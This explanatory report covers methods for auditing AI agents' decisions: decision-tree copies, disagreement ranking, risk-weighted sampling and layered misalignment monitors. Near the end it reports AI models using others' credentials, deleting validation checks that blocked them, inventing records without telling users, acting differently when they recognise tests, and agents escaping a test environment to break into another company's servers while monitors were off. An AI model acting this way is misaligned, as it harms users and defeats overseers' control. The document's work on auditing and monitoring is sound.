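*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a small example of how counting disagreements can favour the worse copy. With one choice of parameters, the example is a corridor of squares numbered from −9 to 9. A run starts at 0 and lasts at most 30 steps. Going down from square −8 earns 30, and reaching square 9 earns 29.5. The best policy, which serves as the agent, goes left eight times and then down. One copy always goes left and another always goes right.

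| Copy | Decisions | Disagreements with the agent | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 10 | 9 | 29.5 |

The copy that always goes left matches the agent until square −8, then walks past the reward. The other copy makes nine errors, but the first eight don't reduce its reward because it can still turn back, and the ninth reduces it by only 0.5.

Q-DAgger, a version of DAgger that Bastani and colleagues developed, measures the loss from each decision by the agent's values:

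loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, copy's action)

The sum of these losses over the states the copy visits equals the agent's return minus the copy's. In the corridor, this sum is 30 for the first copy and 0.5 for the second.

This loss is awkward to use in training because it depends on what the copy does, which keeps changing. Q-DAgger therefore uses an upper limit, the loss from the worst available action, and multiplies it by a measure of whether the copy disagrees. The weight is

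w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, w(s) is the gap between the best and worst action values, which is the importance score Torrey and Taylor used to ration advice. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses this form of the weight. The two formulas differ when the agent chooses badly. With the true values from the ambulance example, a car that drives on has a V of −20, which is also the lowest action value, so the weight is zero, while the gap between best and worst is 28.

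Using the worst action also causes a problem in the corridor. Any unavailable move, such as going down from square 0, ends the run with nothing, so the weight is 30 in every square from −8 to 8. The weighted disagreements total 30 for the copy that always goes left and 270 for the copy that always goes right, so the weighting again favours the worse copy. The result that Bastani and colleagues prove for this example concerns the exact loss, not the weight.

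VIPER, their method for training decision trees, uses the weight as follows:

1. Run the current policy, which is the agent itself in the first round, and record the agent's action in every state reached.
2. Add these examples to the collection.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking each example with a probability proportional to w(s).
4. Train a decision tree on the new set.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

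Suppose the collection has 990 routine states with a weight of 0.1 and ten critical ones with a weight of 10. The critical states make up 1% of the collection but about half of the training set. States like the open hall in the hospital, where every action has the same value, have a weight of zero, so they never appear in the training set. The tree may do anything in those states. This doesn't hurt performance, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what the agent does. The performance guarantee for Q-DAgger does not apply to VIPER, because it requires a kind of training that decision trees don't allow.

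Some agents have action probabilities but no action values. For these, Bastani and colleagues put log π(a|s) in place of Q(s, a). For an agent that takes its most likely action, the weight becomes

w(s) = log(highest probability / lowest probability)

With natural logarithms, this weight is 4.6 at the top of the hospital staircase, where the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. It would still be 3.9 if they were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, because it depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities. The weight is now large whenever the policy gives any action a very low probability. Like the entropy score, it is a reasonable substitute for the gap in value only if training included a bonus for randomness.

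### Reading the tree

An auditor can read a copy's branches or give the whole tree to a program that proves properties of it. Both are practical only if the tree is small. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on critical states. The table gives their main results.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Return of tree and network | What they verified |
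|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, described by seven measurements instead of pixels | 769 | 21 and 21 | How far the measurements can shift before the action changes, at five states |
| Toy Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | 31 | 250 and 250 | The paddle never misses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 are enough | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

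The check on Atari Pong took under three seconds per state. A leading tool for checking neural networks, run on a comparable network, took 12 to 649 seconds each for four of the same five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

A full binary tree with n nodes has (n + 1)/2 leaves, and each leaf is a rule that assigns one action to a range of states. The tree for Atari Pong therefore has 385 rules, which a patient auditor could read in order of the total weight of the states each rule covers. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 rules.

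However, a property proved for the tree may not hold for the network. In toy Pong, the verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, but they could not tell whether the network had faults of its own. They solve this by using the tree in place of the network, so that the policy they verify is the one that acts. If the client keeps the network, an auditor can treat a fault in the tree only as a reason to test the network in the same state.

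A tree can also have a property that the agent lacks. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that their cart-pole controller would settle the pole upright, rather than just keep it from falling. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it did this, although both earned perfect returns. They got a provably stable tree only by copying a different controller, which they computed from the equations of motion.

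### Similar returns, different decisions

Bastani and colleagues judge their trees by return, but an auditor who wants to learn about the agent needs fidelity, meaning how often the copy makes the same decision as the agent. Vasic and colleagues measured both. In cart-pole, the best copies of each type all earned the maximum return of 200, but VIPER's tree matched the agent on 97% of decisions and their own copies on over 99%. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, the agent averaged 190.9, VIPER's best tree about 215 and their best copy over 260. Since that copy outscored the agent by about 70 points, it must act differently in some states that affect the return.

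Requiring a small tree can widen the gap between fidelity and return. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that small trees trained by imitation waste some of their splits on states the tree never reaches. They trained trees to maximise return directly, and seven splits were enough to come close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 environments. Such a tree may be a good replacement for an agent, but it is trained without using the agent's decisions, so reading it reveals nothing about them.

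### Checking the disagreements first

A copy can also help an auditor who never reads it, by providing a list of decisions on which it differs from the agent. The argument for checking those decisions first runs like this:

1. The copy is too simple to reproduce everything the agent does, so it learns the agent's general habits.
2. Where the two disagree, the agent is therefore departing from its habits.
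3. A departure from habit is more likely to be a mistake than a decision that follows it.
4. An auditor who checks disagreements first will therefore find more mistakes than one who checks a random sample.

A disagreement between the copy and the agent may come from the form of the copy rather than from unusual behavior by the agent. Vasic and colleagues describe a square grid with exits on the left and right, where the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. This rule is simple, but an ordinary decision tree tests only one coordinate at a time, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. That takes 9 nodes for a grid five squares wide and 21 for one ten squares wide. A smaller tree would disagree with the agent near the diagonal, where the two exits are about equally far away and the choice hardly matters.

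Weak copies are likely to produce long lists of trivial disagreements with the agent. Even a copy that chooses the agent's action on 97% of steps disagrees with it about six times in a 200-step cart-pole run, and it still earns a perfect return. Amitai and Amir found that two agents typically disagree too often for a person to go through every case, so their method ranks the disagreements.

The claim that departures from an agent's usual behavior tend to be mistakes is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a car has correctly learned to pull over for ambulances, which it meets once in 10,000 decisions. A small decision tree trained to copy the car may leave out this case and keep driving. The audit list would then include one of the car's best decisions, because the tree disagrees with it. If the car had never learned to pull over, it would agree with the tree, and the list would omit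 the mistake.

A faithful copy doesn't help find the agent's mistakes, because it repeats them. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the audit list contains every decision where the copy disagrees with the agent. A copy with 99% fidelity disagrees ten times, so its list can include at most half of the mistakes. A copy with 70% fidelity disagrees 300 times, so its list could include all 20, but at least 280 entries would be false alarms. If disagreements were unrelated to mistakes, either list would do no better than a random sample of the same size.

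The Lunar Lander result is some evidence that disagreements can reveal the agent's mistakes. A copy's losses add up to the return it gives up relative to the agent, so a copy that gets a higher return than the agent must have at least one negative loss. Unless luck explains the difference, the copy sometimes took an action with a higher true value than the agent's. The result does not show how many of the disagreements were like this.

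An auditor with a simulator can look for those cases with the replacement test. At each disagreement, the auditor uses the copy's choice as the default action and then lets the agent finish the run. The copy's choice is usually sensible, so if it leads to a higher average return than the agent's, the agent probably made a mistake. If the two returns are about equal, the disagreement is trivial.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) lets two agents each continue with their own policy, much as Amitai and Amir do, to show how their priorities differ. Because their later decisions can also differ, an auditor could not attribute a difference in outcome to the first decision alone.

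### Comparing a copy with real outcomes

Data on actual outcomes can reveal errors that an agent and its copy share. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used such data to audit risk scores, which are formulas for predicting, for example, whether a borrower will default. The companies that sell these formulas often keep them secret and don't let outsiders submit test cases. The audit needed only past cases with their scores and actual outcomes.

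"Distill-and-Compare" audits a secret risk-scoring formula by training two models on the same cases. The *mimic model* predicts the formula's score, and the *outcome model* predicts what happened. Both add up a separate contribution from each feature, such as age or number of previous offences, so an auditor can subtract one model's contributions from the other's. If the mimic model assigns more risk to a group than the outcome model does, the formula may be treating that group too harshly.

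Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were partly known. One was a simple formula for judging whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It used three features with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had said which eight of the 16 features it used, and the mimic model gave importance only to those eight.

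Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. For people aged 18 and 19, the mimic model predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted its highest risk. The mimic model also rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes warranted. They add that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.

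These findings are less certain than the ones from New York and Chicago, because none of the mimic models reproduced COMPAS well. The typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, even with a more complex type of model, and training on 3,000 more people barely reduced it.

The likely reason is that COMPAS used information missing from the data, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they examined. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a copy lacks something the agent observes.

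Distill-and-Compare ranks features and groups of people, not single decisions. An auditor could, for example, examine decisions about 18-year-olds first, but would still need a way to choose among them. The method also relies on an outcome that the score is meant to predict. An agent's run usually has one outcome for hundreds of decisions, so checking each decision against the outcome would require a model of how much each one contributed to it.

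### Copies of language-model agents

A decision tree needs a short list of measurements as input, and an agent that reads web pages and writes code has no such list. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) instead reduce each message in a run to a type, such as "edit a file" or "tool output". They then build an automaton, a diagram with one state for each type of message and an arrow wherever one type has followed another. On twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states.

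At best, these automata copy an agent's usual behavior. One automaton built from the runs of four language models could replay every run by each of them, which suggests that it mostly captures the tools and tasks the models had in common. An automaton this permissive almost never rules out an action the agent takes.

Cho and colleagues also scored the importance of each state by removing it and measuring the drop in *replay fitness*, the share of a run that the automaton can follow. In 500 runs by a coding agent, the most visited states were not always the most important. The opening system message and the user's request each accounted for 1.9% of visits, and removing them cut fitness by 1.000 and 0.979 respectively. Tool output accounted for 47.2% of visits, but removing it cut fitness by only 0.937. In 2,000 runs by another coding agent, the three most important states ranked in the same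 order by importance as by visits.

This kind of importance has little to do with whether a decision matters. The system message comes first, so without it the automaton cannot follow even one step. In the 500 coding runs, the drops were 1.000 for the system message, 0.979 for the user's request, 0.958 for the agent's use of the command line and 0.937 for the tool output. The first two are not decisions by the agent. Each drop is 0.021 smaller than the one before, as one would expect if the score reflected only how early each type of message first appears.

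Replay fitness also did not predict which runs would fail. Its AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random failing run above a random successful one, was about 0.50, no better than chance. With more detailed features, including error rates in each state, the AUROC reached 0.94 on one dataset.

Some of those features come from surprise, a graded form of disagreement. If the automaton assigns probability P to the agent's next message type, the step's surprise is −log₂ P, which is 1 bit when P is 1/2 and 6 bits when P is 1/64. An auditor could rank steps by surprise, but Cho and colleagues used it only to rank whole runs. They did not check whether the most surprising steps were mistakes.

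Copies that are themselves language models can disagree with the original at every token. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* while training small models to imitate larger ones. As in DAgger, the small model writes the text, and the large one supplies its probabilities for each next token. The researchers used a fixed set of partly written texts to measure how much closer the small model came to the large one after training.

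The size of the disagreement between the two models only roughly predicted what the small model could learn. Training on roughly the 3% of tokens with the most disagreement narrowed the gap by 0.033, compared with 0.021 for a random selection. The gap narrowed by 0.047 when the selection favoured tokens where the large model mostly preferred words that the small model already rated as likely. Training on many of the other disagreements helped little, because the large model preferred words that the small model rated as unlikely.

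An auditor would instead use the small model to learn about the large one. A disagreement that is useless for training the small model could still indicate a mistake by the large one, or a skill that the small one lacks. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues tested using a copy of a large model to rank its decisions for an audit. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in a model's runs and comparing how many an auditor finds by checking disagreements first with how many the auditor finds in a random sample of the same size.

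## Sampling decisions by risk

An auditor with a ranked list of decisions still has to choose which ones to audit. Working down from the top until the budget runs out is a good way to find serious errors, but it leaves the auditor with no idea how many errors are further down.

The *risk* of a decision is the probability that it is an error times what the error would cost:

risk = p × c

Here c is Δ × C from the product p × Δ × C × d at the start of the report. An auditor might estimate p from the agent's uncertainty, and c from the value gap, a safety margin or the kind of action.

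Decisions with equal risk can produce very different audit results. A 50% chance of losing €2 and a 0.1% chance of losing €1,000 both have a risk of €1. Checking 100 decisions of the first kind will find about 50 small errors, while checking 100 of the second kind will find none about 90% of the time, although both prevent the same loss on average.

### Finding errors and counting them

Suppose an agent has made 10,000 decisions and the auditor can check 100. A risk score divides the decisions into a high-risk group of 100, with 10 errors, and a low-risk group of 9,900, with 99 errors. The auditor knows the size of each group but not how many errors it contains.

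A uniform random sample of 100 decisions includes, on average, one high-risk decision and 0.1 high-risk errors. About nine in ten such samples would miss all 10 high-risk errors. Checking the whole high-risk group finds all 10, but the result would be the same whether the low-risk group contained no errors, 99 or 5,000.

If the auditor instead checks 50 random decisions from each group, the audit finds on average 5 high-risk errors and 0.5 low-risk ones. The combined error rate in this sample is too high to apply to all decisions, because the high-risk group makes up half of the sample but only 1% of the decisions. Scaling 5.5 errors in 100 checks up to 10,000 decisions would give 550 errors, when the true number is 109.

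Statisticians correct for this with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each finding by its chance of selection:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / qᵢ

The sum is over the decisions checked, yᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the chance that the audit would include decision i. Each high-risk decision had a 50/100 chance of being included, so an error there counts as 2. Each low-risk decision had a 50/9,900 chance, so an error there counts as 198. On average, the estimate is 5 × 2 + 0.5 × 198 = 109, which is the true number of errors.

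The correction works because an error with a chance qᵢ of selection adds 1/qᵢ to the estimate when the audit includes it and nothing otherwise, which averages out to 1. It fails if qᵢ is zero for any error, because no weight can make up for a decision the auditor could never have picked. An audit of only the top-ranked decisions therefore cannot estimate the total number of errors. The auditor also has to set the chances before looking, because decisions swapped in on a hunch have no known chance of selection and so cannot be weighted correctly.

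An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one audit. With the 50/50 split, each low-risk error found adds 198 to the estimated total, compared with 100 in a uniform sample. About 60% of audits with this split would find no low-risk errors, giving an estimate of around 10, while about 30% would find one, giving an estimate of around 208.

The same formula estimates the total cost of the errors if yᵢ is the cost of each one. Suppose a high-risk error costs €1,000 and a low-risk error €10, so the true total is €10,990. The table compares the three plans. The standard deviation measures how much each plan's estimate varies from audit to audit.

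| Plan for 100 audits | High-risk errors found | Standard deviation of the estimated number (true value 109) | Standard deviation of the estimated cost (true value €10,990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1 | 103 | €31,500 |
| 50 from each group | 5 | 139 | €3,300 |
| All from the high-risk group | 10 | No estimate | No estimate |

The 50/50 split is worse than a uniform sample for estimating the number of errors but nearly ten times as precise for estimating their cost. Most errors are in the low-risk group, but those in the high-risk group account for most of the cost. An auditor should therefore decide which total to estimate before dividing the budget.

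### Why some audits should stay random

The 50 low-risk checks find only half an error on average, but they are the only way to tell whether the ranking works. Suppose the auditor finds errors in 10% of the high-risk decisions checked. The risk score is useful if the error rate among low-risk decisions is 1%, but useless if that rate is also 10%.

Random checks can also find dangers that the risk score misses, provided the auditor recognises them. Suppose the 9,900 low-risk decisions include 10 in which a car failed to pull over for an ambulance. An audit of only the highest-scoring decisions would never include one of these. Fifty random checks have only a 5% chance of including at least one, but if the auditor repeats the audit every week and the car keeps making the mistake at the same rate, the chance rises to about 93% over a year.

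Drawing a share of the checks at random also limits the weights when the auditor uses a continuous risk score instead of two groups. Without that share, a decision with a very low score might have a one-in-a-million chance of selection, and finding an error there would add a million to the estimated number of errors. If the auditor draws 20 of the 100 checks uniformly from all 10,000 decisions, every decision has at least a 0.2% chance of selection, so no error can count as more than 500 errors.

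Twenty random checks are too few to show that errors are rare. If 1% of decisions are wrong, 20 checks will find no errors 82% of the time. It takes about 300 random checks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

### Predicting failures from weaker agents

Random testing takes many more trials when an agent seldom fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε random trials. If one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a car company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles before it knew whether to release the car.

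The experiments used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. After training for 300,000 runs, the humanoid fell about once in every 110,000 runs. A network that learned to predict failures from this agent alone would need far more runs than the agent's training took.

Uesato and colleagues instead trained their predictor on records of the same agent at earlier stages of training, when it failed more often. The network received the starting conditions of a run, such as the shape of the track or the position of the humanoid's joints, and how far training had progressed. It output f, the probability of failure. The records already existed, so this required no extra runs.

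To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the final agent from the one with the highest f, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. They drew starting conditions with unequal probabilities and weighted each failure by the ordinary probability of its starting condition divided by its probability in the test. This weight plays the same role as 1/qᵢ. The table gives the number of runs they needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

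| Task | To find one failure, random testing | To find one failure, predictor | To estimate the rate, random testing | To estimate the rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor made finding a failure 198 times as fast in driving and 3,100 times as fast for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times as fast. Estimation sped up less because it has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind. The estimate has to include even the kinds the predictor rates as unlikely, because these have the largest weights.

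The best strategies for finding a failure and for estimating the failure rate also differ in theory. If f were exactly right, the fastest way to find a failure would be to test the most dangerous starting condition repeatedly. The most precise estimate would come from sampling each condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times √f. A start with a 4% chance of failure would then get twice the boost of one with a 1% chance, instead of the four times it would get from multiplying by f.

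For the 10,000 decisions in the earlier example, the square-root rule assigns about three of the 100 checks to the high-risk group, whereas a uniform sample would include one. This reduces the standard deviation of the estimated number of errors only from 103 to 101. To estimate the total cost of errors, the auditor also multiplies by the cost of an error, which assigns about 75 of the checks to the high-risk group and lowers the standard deviation of the estimated cost to about €2,600.

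The predictor is useful only if strong and weak versions of the agent fail in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. For the humanoid, this method needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those particular cases without becoming safe in general. An auditor who only rechecks old mistakes could miss other failures in the same way.

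If the predictor rates a dangerous situation as safe, the audit will usually miss it and underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result whenever it includes several failures. In the worst case, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone.

### Making traffic more dangerous

Choosing the starting conditions is less useful on a long drive, where other drivers can create danger at any moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tested self-driving cars by training the vehicles around them. These vehicles usually behave like ordinary traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network has learned.

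That network is hard to train because ordinary driving provides almost no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every state in which a crash was not realistically possible within a short time, such as one second, and treated the remaining states as consecutive. In one experiment, where the surrounding vehicles tried to make the car crash as often as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same training method made no progress when it used all the steps.

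A one-second limit suits this purpose, but an auditor who used it to filter a recording might discard an earlier decision that led to the crash, such as pulling out to overtake with too little room.

Feng and colleagues estimated the crash rate in ordinary traffic by weighting each test crash by the ratio of its events' probability in ordinary traffic to their probability in the test. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests with the trained traffic and 0.000016% with ordinary traffic, so each crash in the trained traffic counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of an ordinary crash. The method needed an average of 91,000 tests to reach a set precision, instead of 190 million, making it about 2,100 times as fast. It was about 2,400 times as fast at a simulated roundabout, and the speed-up across all experiments ranged from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold.

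The researchers also put a real car on test tracks and had it react to simulated traffic. The same simulated traffic, without further training, was then used to test a second driving model, and it produced an accurate crash rate about 1,000 times as fast as ordinary testing.

One version of the method underestimated the crash rate. In that version, the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, and it caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress. The number of errors an audit finds is therefore a poor measure of how well it estimates the total. Feng and colleagues fixed the problem by collecting the training data with a separate traffic policy that never changed.

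### Rare outputs of language models

A language model may answer billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses small tests to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set. The method starts with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given behavior. This probability distinguishes a query that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in a billion, which a single harmless answer cannot do.

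The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries, n, in a regular way:

−log p(n) = k × n^(−β)

Here one query in n has a probability above p(n), and k and β are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, as n grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability above 10⁻², or 1%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 10⁻¹, or 10%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have shown nothing wrong.

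Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

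The fit depends on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can distort it. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send later. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword because this is quick to compute. That probability may differ from the chance of a useful answer in any wording.

Even when no single query is dangerous, small probabilities add up. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is

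1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 queries each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Auditing only the few ranked riskiest would miss nearly all of that risk.

Developers also search for rare failures directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that some serious failures may never appear in routine use, or may be too damaging to wait for. The company gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to change a task or its environment, see how the model responds, and adjust the next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

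This is a search in Uesato and colleagues' sense. The auditor agents pursue whatever seems promising, so nobody knows how likely they were to reach a given situation, and their findings can't be weighted to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI turns some findings into fixed tests that it can repeat on later models. It relies on monitoring for evidence about real use, but warns that monitors may miss misbehavior and that its own researchers' work may not resemble other people's.

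Fixed tests can also give the wrong failure rate if the model recognises them. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means responding to a test's apparent purpose, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating their failure rates.

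### How developers choose what to review

To study how people use agents, Anthropic sampled tool calls at random and had its model, Claude, rate the risk of each from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. This score is closer to c, the harm an error would do, than to p × c. The groups of similar actions with the highest average scores included planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0), moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and it could not see whether they had real effects.

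A first pass like this makes rare actions much easier to review. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would see about eight of them. With Claude's labels, the reviewer could choose all 1,000 from the roughly 8,000 such calls. The reviewer should still check a few of the other 99.2%, because Claude may have mislabelled some of them.

A uniform sample of tool calls overrepresents agents that make many calls. An agent that makes 1,000 calls is 100 times as likely to supply any given item in the sample as one that makes ten. Anthropic notes that its figures overrepresent long jobs such as software engineering for this reason. To estimate the share of jobs that include an irreversible action, an auditor would need to know how many calls each job involved, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' calls into sessions.

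People who use agents also choose what to review, usually without a score. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action by default. New users turn off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from checking everything to stepping in when something looks wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An auditor can therefore use interruptions to find where users noticed problems.

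Since at least late 2025, OpenAI has used models to decide what people should review. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that read the company's internal coding sessions after they ended, including the agents' reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in five months the system read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to examine. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. As with any audit of only the top-ranked cases, the alerts cannot be used to estimate how many problems were in the runs that the model passed.

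OpenAI's newer system adds a random share. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring followed by a human response, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that the early layers use little computing power and the later ones more:

1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms.
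2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Each problem found in this sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity, so if the reviewing model confirmed three, the best estimate would be about 60. The sample could still miss rare problems. If the probes missed ten independent cases, there would be a 60% chance that the sample contained none of them.

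The random share tests the probes but not the reviewing model, which could miss the same problems they do. OpenAI also tests the whole system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reports that the training runs of the most advanced models and all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

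Auditors can also choose conversations based on how users reacted. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect from people's responses when a model has done something wrong and work out what it was. This can reveal kinds of failure that no one thought to test for, but only if users notice them.

No sampling method can select decisions that never enter the pool. In July 2026, agents running on one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that this began during cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running, so those decisions could not be selected. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behavior with its current monitors on. In the replay, the monitors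 alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

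## Which tokens and sentences decide a language model's answer

An auditor who ranks or samples decisions needs a list of them, but a language model's output doesn't come divided into decisions. The model writes one token at a time, and each token is a choice. So is each sentence, since the model could have written a different one, and so is a tool call such as sending an email. The solutions to maths problems studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. An auditor could treat such a solution as 4,208 decisions or as 144. Text of that length leading up to one tool call could also count as a single decision.

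Ranking tokens can give a different picture from ranking sentences. The change in an answer's probability over a sentence is the sum of the changes at its tokens, so large changes can cancel out and small ones can add up. Suppose the fifth token of a 30-token sentence raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 80%, and the twentieth lowers it back to 50%. Both tokens rank high, but the sentence has no net effect. If each of the 30 tokens instead raises the chance by one percentage point, no token stands out, but the sentence raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

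### Tokens where the answer forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for *forking tokens*, where swapping one token for another likely one leads to a very different result. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven tasks:

1. Let the model write one answer.
2. At each token, list up to ten options that had a probability of at least 5%.
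3. For each option, let the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. Have a second model extract the final answers, and weight them by the probability of the text that led to them.

One question required the model to identify an actress by her date of birth. At first, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the 34th token began the name of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year, and the model became almost certain to answer with her name. A person checking the facts would find that fork easily. Another fork, in a maths problem, was an opening bracket that only introduced some extra information. The most likely answer was $3,528 with the bracket and $504 with a different token, neither of which was the correct answer, 21.

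The model's likely answer changed abruptly at least once in 27% to 43% of responses on four maths and question-answering tasks. This happened in 63% of responses when the model had to join the last letters of several names, and never when it had to keep track of a coin.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that the model would write a whole response without choosing any token that sharply changed the outcome. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. It was this low because small risks at many tokens add up. An auditor explaining one recorded answer can concentrate on the tokens in it, but predicting the model's behavior also requires knowing which alternative tokens would have sharply changed the outcome.

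Sampling at every token is slow, so researchers have looked for a quicker sign of a fork. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy tended to connect or redirect the reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas had the lowest averages.

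They then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, but let only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy affect the training. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

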